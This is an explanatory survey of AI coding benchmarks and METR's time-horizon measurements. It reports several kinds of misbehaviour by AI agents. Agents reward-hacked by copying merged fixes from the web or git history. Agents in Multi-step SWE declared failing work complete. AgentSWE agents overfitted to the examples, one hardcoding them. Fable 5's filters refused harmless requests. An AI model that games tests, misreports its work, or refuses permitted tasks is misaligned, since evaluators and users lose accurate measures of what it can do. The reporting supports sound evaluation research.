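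In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which a team at the data company Scale AI had designed to be harder and less exposed to contamination (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects. The team published 731 of them and kept 858 secret to check later for overfitting. The other 276 use private code that the team bought from start-ups.

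The public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone distributing a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. They also left out trivial changes. The original fixes average 107 lines across four files, about three times as long as those in the first SWE-bench.

To make the tests fairer, people added a list of requirements to each issue and, where necessary, the names used in the tests. One task is to extend Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue of books, so that it can fetch missing details from Google Books. The requirements include the name of a new function, stage_from_google_books, and an instruction to skip a book if Google returns more than one result.

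When Deng and colleagues withheld these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the fall to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. The additions therefore make the grading fairer, but they also remove some of the programmer's work, such as deciding what should happen when Google returns two results.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months. This exaggerates the improvement, because the 23.3% was GPT-5's score at a medium reasoning setting, with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per attempt. At a high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% in the paper's main results, which list the step limit but no spending cap. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 17.6% to 42.7% between the same two sets of results.

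The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The highest score in the main results of Deng and colleagues' paper was 43.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Measured from that score, the rise was 37 percentage points instead of 57, which is still a large gain for eight months.

Models did worse on the start-ups' private code. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, 17.8%, compared with 22.7% on the public tasks under the two-dollar limit. The models are unlikely to have seen the private code in training, so contamination may explain part of the gap, but the private projects may also have been harder.

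### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and attempted solutions by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

In one review, coding agents inspected each project, ran its tests and investigated why models had failed. A researcher then made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) as broken. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. It describes four main kinds of fault, some of which raise scores while others lower them.

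| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the code that the prompt does not mention | Lowers them |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests check | Lowers them |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the request | Raises them |

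Low-coverage tests let incomplete programs pass, such as the faulty median function. Strict tests and faulty prompts can cause complete programs to fail. They also give a model that has memorized the original fix an advantage over an equally skilled model that has not, because it can fill in the details missing from the prompt.

Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them do not simply cancel out. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks and failed 144. If the engineers are right that 249 tasks are broken, the model must have passed at least 105 of them. Low coverage was the label the engineers chose most often on about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and it could explain many of these passes. The model must have passed at least 36 other broken tasks despite overly strict tests or a faulty prompt.

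The 30% figure is uncertain. OpenAI closely reviewed only the flagged tasks and may have missed faults in the other 445. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result, because its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on the benchmark, well behind Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. However, anyone can inspect the public tasks.

### Agents that copied the fix

Agents can also look up the answer while they work. A repository's history may include changes made after the issue was reported, and the merged fix is usually on the web. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, measures how often agents do this. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend.

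Jain had an AI model read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks, without telling it which attempts had passed. In 57% of the attempts, Opus found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's history. In 63% of its successful attempts, Opus used a fix it had retrieved instead of working one out.

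Cursor then removed the project history and blocked the web, except for downloads of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point.

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, but it lost only 14 points when Cursor blocked access to the answers. It therefore seems to have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without copying, although it may have remembered some fixes from training. Part of the drop might come from tasks where it needed online documentation that a programmer would be free to read.

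Copying had a larger effect on the apparent rate of progress. Jain repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes as 300 tasks in nine programming languages. In the usual setup, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6. When Cursor blocked access to the answers, the lead fell to 6.0 points. More than half of the apparent improvement came from conditions that let the newer model look up fixes.

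Published scores may not reflect this much copying. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro was 69.2%, according to The Decoder. That is close to Cursor's result with the answers closed off and far below the 87.1% it measured with them available. The scores can't be compared exactly because the scaffolds differ, and Jain found that agents copied more often when told to keep working without stopping.

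The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, caught agents doing the same thing. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that CAIS hid the project history and blocked GitHub's websites, and warns that stronger models may find other ways around the restrictions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to its own testing, describes similar precautions and labels the benchmark "Flawed". The developers of SWE-bench have also removed later changes from the project histories they supply. SWE-Bench Pro remains in use. *Intern-S2-Preview*, published in August 2026, reports testing on a version altered to keep agents from finding answers in the history.

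### Would maintainers merge the code?

Maintainers also judge qualities that tests ignore, such as whether code follows the project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how much difference this makes. (A PR is a pull request, and "main" is a project's official version.)

METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in Verified: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 tasks, from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each change.

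The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had merged all of them. This shows how much such decisions vary from one reviewer or occasion to another. To allow for that, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Models scored higher on the tests than with the maintainers in all three projects.

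Some of the rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the reported bug or broke other code. The models differed in ways that the test scores did not show. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, and GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

The gap was also large when METR converted the results into task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests, but on tasks of only about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. METR cautions that these estimates are unstable because Verified contains few long tasks.

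It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores improved by 9.6 points a year less than the test scores, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a very wide margin of error, when METR counted only the models that were the best available at their release.

METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured AI because projects normally expect a programmer to supply them. However, each model was at a disadvantage because it had a single attempt and received no comments. Human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and the merged versions in the study already included any such revisions. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it did not test any model released in 2026. The results therefore show how far test scores overstated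 the value of unrevised code from those five models, but they do not establish the limit of what agents can do with feedback.

METR also checked for the opposite error, tests that reject good code. Maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. OpenAI's audit suggests that tests reject good code more often than this. But the METR sample was small and not random, and a maintainer may reject a change for reasons unrelated to why it failed the tests.

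### Ranking models with a flawed benchmark

METR says benchmarks can still help people compare models. An impossible test lowers every model's score without changing their ranking. Faulty tests also cannot explain most of the rise in scores on Verified between 2024 and 2025, because the same tests were used throughout. Brand and Denain argue that even a near-perfect score on Verified would be useful to know, since it would mean that engineers could hand many small repairs to models and spend more time on design and new features.

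Rankings are less reliable when a flaw helps some models more than others. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored about three points higher than Opus 4.6 in the usual setup, but more than four points lower when Cursor blocked access to the answers. Scaffolds can also help some models more than others. CAIS found that the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 37.4% on SWE-Bench Pro with a basic command-line scaffold and 52.1% with OpenAI's Codex. The full-sized model gained only about four points from the same switch, so the gap between the two models almost disappeared.

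OpenAI now wants benchmarks to use tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing AI, as some newer benchmarks do. A new task has no published fix to memorise or copy, at least at first, and its author can make sure that the description and the tests agree. Better tests would not solve the problem that METR found, because code can pass a fair test and still be too poorly written to merge.

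Most benchmarks also leave out the work of deciding what to build. *SLR-Eval* found that 24 of 26 software benchmarks that AI companies used for major model releases between October 2025 and October 2026 give the model a specification and treat it as correct and complete. In its own 58 tasks, agents have to find and correct weaknesses in real design proposals for projects such as Linux and Kubernetes, and their answers are compared with what expert reviewers said. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1. A perfect score means matching the combined judgment of a group of reviewers, so a single human expert would probably fall short too.

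## Multi-step SWE and other tests of longer software work

A SWE-bench task ends when the agent submits one change, but programmers usually have to keep working with code they wrote earlier. Several benchmarks from 2026 test this longer work, or parts of a programmer's job other than fixing bugs. The best scores on them range from under 20% to about 67%, compared with 97% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gap comes from weaknesses in the models, and some from strict grading and deliberately difficult tasks.

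### How Multi-step SWE works

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark of 69 tasks. Each task is a sequence of 5 to 15 requests, or steps, about the same program. The agent has two to four hours for each step and starts from the code it left at the end of the previous one. The time limit for a whole task is between 10 and 60 hours.

In one task, the agent has to write an interpreter for the programming language Lua, a program that runs Lua code. It starts with the manual for Lua 5.1 and no code. In the next four steps, it has to upgrade the interpreter to versions 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5. Most of what worked before must keep working, but some behaviour has to change. For example, Lua 5.3 treats whole numbers as a separate type, which alters the results of some calculations. If the agent scattered its number handling across the program in the first step, it has a lot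 to rewrite in the third step.

After each step, the grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and runs hidden tests. For Lua 5.4, the tests include the language's official test suite and a set of sample programs, some of which a correct interpreter must reject. Most steps also repeat checks on earlier behaviour. The agent passes a step only if every check succeeds, and it solves the task only if it passes every step. After failing a step, the agent continues and may fix the mistake later, but the task still counts as unsolved.

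The other tasks include adding features release by release, moving old web applications to newer software, and speeding up a library without changing its output. An agent passes a step in a speed task only if its code runs faster than the reference solution.

### Success by step and by task

Suppose a task requires an agent to pass eight independent steps, and the agent has a 90% chance of passing each one. Its chance of completing the task is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

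Zeng and colleagues gave nine models four attempts at each task.

| Model | Steps passed | Whole tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% |
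| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% |

No model succeeded in any attempt on 38 of the 69 tasks (55%). Opus 5.5 solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. Its lead over Fable 5.1 could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for its 18.5% score runs from 11.6% to 25.7%.

If Opus 5.5 had a 56.8% chance of passing each step, independently of the others, it would solve only about 1% of eight-step tasks. It did much better because its passes were clustered in consecutive steps. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

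Inherited errors would produce this pattern, but so would differences in program difficulty and model skill. A program that is too hard for a model at step three is probably still too hard at step four, and stronger models account for more of the passes. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to also test models on the later steps starting from correct code. Zeng and colleagues have not yet done this.

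### Why errors accumulate

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes tests in which agents either built on their own code or started each stage from a correct version. According to *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a related benchmark, the pass rate fell from 80% to 38% when agents had to build on their own work. In one project, Gemini 3 Flash with a correct starting point did better than the stronger models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 without one.

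*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) attributes the added difficulty to mistakes that agents leave behind, not to AI-written code in general. In one example, an agent's first change to a Python library failed its tests. The agent's next change extended the defect instead of repairing it, and also failed. The same agent succeeded when it started from the human developers' code.

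Agents rarely go back to look for such mistakes. *FeatureArc* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, reports on ten agents that developed 73 features in stages. After a failed stage, they did not notice the earlier error about 95% of the time.

In 52% of the failed steps in Multi-step SWE, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it listed specific faults or missing features but stopped anyway, usually with about an hour left. Lack of time explains few of the failures, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit.

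Agents often stopped once the visible tests, or tests they had written themselves, all passed. Fable 5.1's program for laying out web pages passed every visible test but got the size of floats (boxes that text flows around) wrong. Two visible tests and 22 hidden tests covered floats. An agent's own tests are little help if it has misread the instructions, because they are based on the same misreading. In successful attempts at the same steps, agents were more likely to compare their program with an independent reference.

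Accumulated errors are only part of the explanation, because many attempts failed near the start. Averaged over the first fifth of a task, only 54.7% of Opus 5.5's attempts had passed every step so far. The first step can be very large. In a task to build an interpreter for the language PHP, the reference solution to the first step has about 37,000 lines of code. A programmer with four hours would have to write more than two lines a second to match it, so failing this step does not show that an agent is worse than a person given the same time.

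Later steps can also be inherently harder. One task follows 14 successive versions of the rules for the Ethereum blockchain. The nine models made 36 attempts at it. Between 13 and 16 attempts passed each of the first seven steps, and between three and six passed each of the last three, which introduced new cryptography. Three attempts, two by Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-6.1 Sol, passed all 14 steps in about seven hours.

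### ExpertCrowd-SWE: partial credit in unfamiliar code

All-or-nothing grading doesn't show how close an agent came to solving a task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that gives partial credit instead. Its 100 tasks are requests for changes to 87 software projects, written by engineers from the freelance network Toptal who know the code well. The agent has to find the relevant code itself. The typical request is only 148 words long, while the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. The solutions are unpublished, so agents cannot copy them as they could on SWE-bench.

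Each task has a list of criteria whose weights add up to 1. The task's author can mark some criteria as essential. If an agent fails an essential criterion, its score is capped, for example at 0.60, so an agent that would otherwise earn 0.85 gets 0.60. Some tasks also set conditions, such as leaving the project's existing tests unchanged, and an agent that breaks one scores zero.

In October 2026 Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, too close to separate statistically. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%, while Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 scored between 32% and 34%.

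Only 26.6% of Opus 5.5's attempts earned full credit, so pass/fail grading would have cut its score by more than half. The four lowest-scoring models would all have scored between 1% and 4%, although Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly better than the other three.

The two leading models also differed in reliability. Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 47 tasks in at least one of five attempts, but on only nine tasks in all five. Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15. Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice for someone who can check several attempts and pick the best, and Astra for someone who needs the first attempt to be right.

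Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models, so these scores do not measure what share of ordinary requests the models can handle. They also discarded and reran attempts that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. This may have raised those models' scores a little.

### SWE Atlas: questions, tests and restructuring

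Programmers also spend time working out how existing code behaves, writing tests for it and tidying it up. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, tests all three activities with 284 tasks.

In 124 of the tasks, the agent answers a question about a large program, usually by running it. An AI judge compares the answer with a list of facts that experts consider necessary, and the agent fails if the answer leaves out any of them. One question is why an email-forwarding service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 reproduced the fault and traced a message to the wrong account, but failed because it never tried a reply address that matched no contact.

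In another 90 tasks, the agent writes tests that must pass on the working program and fail after the grader disables the code they are supposed to check. In one task, the grader replaced a function for processing mail with one that did nothing and returned 0. GPT-5.4 had tested a case in which the correct result was also 0, so its test still passed.

The remaining 70 tasks involve refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Every model passed the tests on 60% to 80% of these tasks. The AI judge also checks that the agent moved everything it should have and removed what was no longer needed, and the models met these requirements much less often. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a new function but left the old ones it had been told to delete.

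In Raghavendra and colleagues' May 2026 paper, GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 43.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 41.9%. Newer models have since scored much higher. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard for questions about code, the best score has risen from 40.8% to 63.2%, set by Claude Opus 5. On Scale Labs' test-writing tasks, it has risen from 44.4% to 67.0%, set by Claude Fable 5.1. For refactoring, Scale Labs had recorded a smaller rise by June, from 48.6% to 54.8%, which is within the margin of error.

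Some of these scores reflect more than programming skill. Scale Labs changed the test-writing tasks after noticing that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were looking up published solutions. On the questions, Fable 5 scored 39.0%, partly because its security filters blocked harmless requests and Scale Labs counted each blocked request as a failure.

### SLR-Eval: finding faults in a design

*SLR-Eval* covers an earlier stage of the work by having agents find and correct faults in design proposals. Its tasks come from seven large projects whose maintainers discuss major changes in public before anyone writes the code.

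One proposal concerned Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across many computers. Suppose two programs each need four graphics processors to start, and only four are available. If Kubernetes gives two to each program, each waits for the two that the other holds. The proposal was meant to prevent this by starting all the parts of a program together. But Kubernetes would still have reserved processors one at a time, so the programs could have blocked each other anyway. The reviewers noticed this problem, and an agent earns credit for noticing it too.

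The researchers turned the reviewers' comments into 1,726 criteria, weighted by importance. An agent gains credit for each criterion it meets and loses credit for each one it contradicts. They tested 23 agents, counting each effort setting of a model as a separate agent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.447, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.420, while GPT-6 Astra scored about 0.30. Of all the criteria, 35.6% were not met by any agent. Agents were worst at noticing what a proposal had left out. Opus 5.5 was better at finding faults (0.489) than at fixing them (0.393).

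A valid criticism that no reviewer made earns nothing, because the researchers had no reliable way to grade it. An agent can therefore score low because it finds different problems from the reviewers, who averaged 15 per proposal. Scores also depend on the amount of computing used. At a lower effort setting, which cost about a tenth as much, Opus 5.5 scored only 0.274.

### AgentSWE: building an agent from a written requirement

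*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on building other agents, each for a particular job such as translating scientific papers. Ten tasks involve building an agent from scratch, ten involve adding abilities to an existing agent, and five involve raising an existing agent's score on a benchmark. In the first 20 tasks, the coding agent receives a written requirement and two example cases. The graders run the finished agent on six hidden cases and score the results from 0 to 100, with partial credit.

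DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best average for new agents, at 19.1, and tied with GPT-5.5 for the best average for additions, at 31.6. In the other five tasks, no model closed more than 5% of the average gap between the starting score and a perfect score.

The coding agents often fitted the new agents they built to the example cases. In 11 attempts, the new agent scored at least 90 on the examples, but these 11 averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One had the two examples written directly into its code. Many of the new agents did not work at all. Of the runs on hidden cases that the researchers traced, 58% failed a basic check, nearly always because the new agent crashed or ran out of time.

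The results are less current than those of the other benchmarks. The main comparison included GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two DeepSeek V4 models and a small Qwen3.6 model, but no Anthropic models. Each model had only one attempt per task, although results varied widely when Wang and colleagues repeated some tasks. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts.

### Why the scores are low

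All-or-nothing grading explains much of the low score on Multi-step SWE. It can count useful work as a failure, especially in the speed tasks, where the agent's code was correct but no faster than the reference solution in 88.2% of the failed steps. The step score is a better guide for a programmer who will review each change before asking for the next, while the task score matters more if nobody will check the agent's work until the end.

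SLR-Eval and AgentSWE give partial credit and scores are still low, so strict grading cannot explain their results. On both AgentSWE and Multi-step SWE, agents relied too heavily on visible examples and reported success when the program did not work. When Wang and colleagues told an agent to write extra test cases and test its product from start to finish, its average score on one task rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which could be chance, and its score on another barely changed.

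A score of 20% or 60% also partly reflects how hard the designers made the test, because they have to leave out tasks that all the best models can do in order to tell those models apart. Changes in scores on the same tasks over time are more informative. The gain of 22 percentage points on SWE Atlas questions suggests that many of the early failures did not reflect a lasting limit. The main results of the five benchmarks do not include programmers working under the same conditions, so they do not show how far the models are from human performance.

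### A C compiler written from scratch

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a much larger project at Anthropic. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C in two weeks, without internet access. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. This one has about 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor. It also passes 99% of the tests in most standard test collections for C compilers.

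The model cost just under $20,000 to run, not counting Carlini's time. Carlini wrote none of the compiler but put a good deal of effort into making the project work, mostly through tests and feedback for the agents. When the agents began breaking old features each time they added a new one, Carlini set up automatic checks on every change.

When compiling Linux, all 16 agents kept finding the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve those files, so each agent could work on a different bug.

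The finished compiler had serious defects. Its code was too large for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it used GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced even with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking features that had worked.

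A C compiler is also an unusually favourable project for AI. The language has a detailed standard, large test collections already exist, and an agent can check its results against GCC. Few commercial projects have anything equivalent. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, but argued that software design and maintenance become more important as AI takes over writing code.

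Agents have since built some of the parts that Carlini's compiler lacked. *TinyMonOS* (November 2026) describes a small operating system for which an agent also wrote the compiler, assembler and linker. These tools can rebuild themselves without an outside compiler.

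## METR's time horizon: measuring AI by how long tasks take people

METR's time horizon compares models on a single scale, measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. In March 2025, the best public models could complete tasks that take people about an hour. In November 2026, they could complete tasks that take up to 27 hours. Outside researchers who reanalysed METR's earlier data found that the rapid growth holds up well, but the estimate for any one model can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

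### Timing people and testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. A computer can grade all of them.

| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names | 3 seconds |
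| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies to run on a graphics chip, aiming to make it 30 times as fast | 8 hours |

METR paid professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt the tasks while being timed. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates its length.

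Each model then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a score, such as how fast a program runs, and for these METR sets a pass mark based on what people achieved.

### Reading the horizon off a curve

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its success rates and the logarithm of human time. The contest rating formula has the same shape, with a problem's rating where METR uses a task's length. If the logarithms are to base 2, so that each unit is one doubling in length, the formula is

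p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Software finds the values of h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable. METR gives less weight to each task that belongs to a family of similar problems, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

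Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is three doublings shorter than 8 hours, so the model has an 86% chance of completing it. Its chance on a 16-hour task is 35%.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing that by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore 8 hours divided by 2^2.31, or about 1.6 hours.

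Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap may be larger for newer models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report from May 2026 that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

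The curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing programs. A curve with a different formula ranked the models in nearly the same order. Success may fall because every extra hour of work adds another chance of a fatal mistake. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the early part of a long task may not resemble a short task, so researchers cannot assume that the two are equally risky.

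### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task.

The 50% figure is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose agent fails a task therefore has less to gain from running it again than the 50% figure suggests.

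A programmer's daily work rarely comes with the complete instructions and automatic grading that METR's tasks have, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do that work. Horizons also vary widely between fields, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### Estimates from 2019 to early 2026

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models when METR first published its results in March 2025, reached about an hour. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that pace it grows about 3.3-fold a year.

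METR also read a sample of failed attempts to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 model from 2023 kept repeating an action that did not work. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only 2 of 32. It was more likely to give up too early, which accounted for half of its failures, although its failures were on harder tasks.

In January 2026 METR revised its task set, adding 73 tasks and removing 15 for a total of 228, according to *Time Horizon 1.1*. Many of the tasks METR removed or changed had been confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The revision lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones.

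| Model | Original estimate | Revised estimate | Confidence interval for the revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

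These changes made the recent trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Growth since 2024 was faster than the long-run average with either set of tasks, but the choice of tasks affects how much faster.

Models soon became too capable for the revised task set to measure reliably. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the estimate was very uncertain. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the graph in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

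### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks for METR's November update and found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. They estimate that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The 27 hours is not directly comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, because the tasks are different and the earlier estimate was very uncertain.

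On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. In an optimisation task, the goal is to get the best possible result on some measure, such as a program's speed. METR had already seen fast progress on this kind of work. Its older set includes several eight-hour optimisation problems from machine-learning research, where passing means matching the average score of people who worked for about that long. Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of them, while Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, passed every attempt. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. These tasks suit an agent because it can try many versions and measure each one.

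METR also tested models on work that needs judgment. One task was designing AI evaluations, where models have improved but produced nothing METR's staff found useful. Another was scoring philosophical arguments, which Newsroom America reports the models did worse than people. METR had also tested conceptual reasoning in September, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (METR, 2026). That assessment also included Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

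Judgment matters to whether AI can speed up its own development. A researcher has to choose which experiment is worth running, and may not learn for months whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has been sceptical of broad conclusions from coding tests, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The update is therefore much stronger evidence of rapid progress in work that can be checked than of equally rapid progress in judgment.

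### Too few long tasks

The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the set had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra considers this good evidence that the model can do some very long tasks, but does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

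A few tasks can change such an estimate a lot. About 15% of the tasks are public, and a model might have seen them in training. When METR (2026) excluded them in a March analysis, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from the optimisation problems on which the model had improved so much. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a few tasks.

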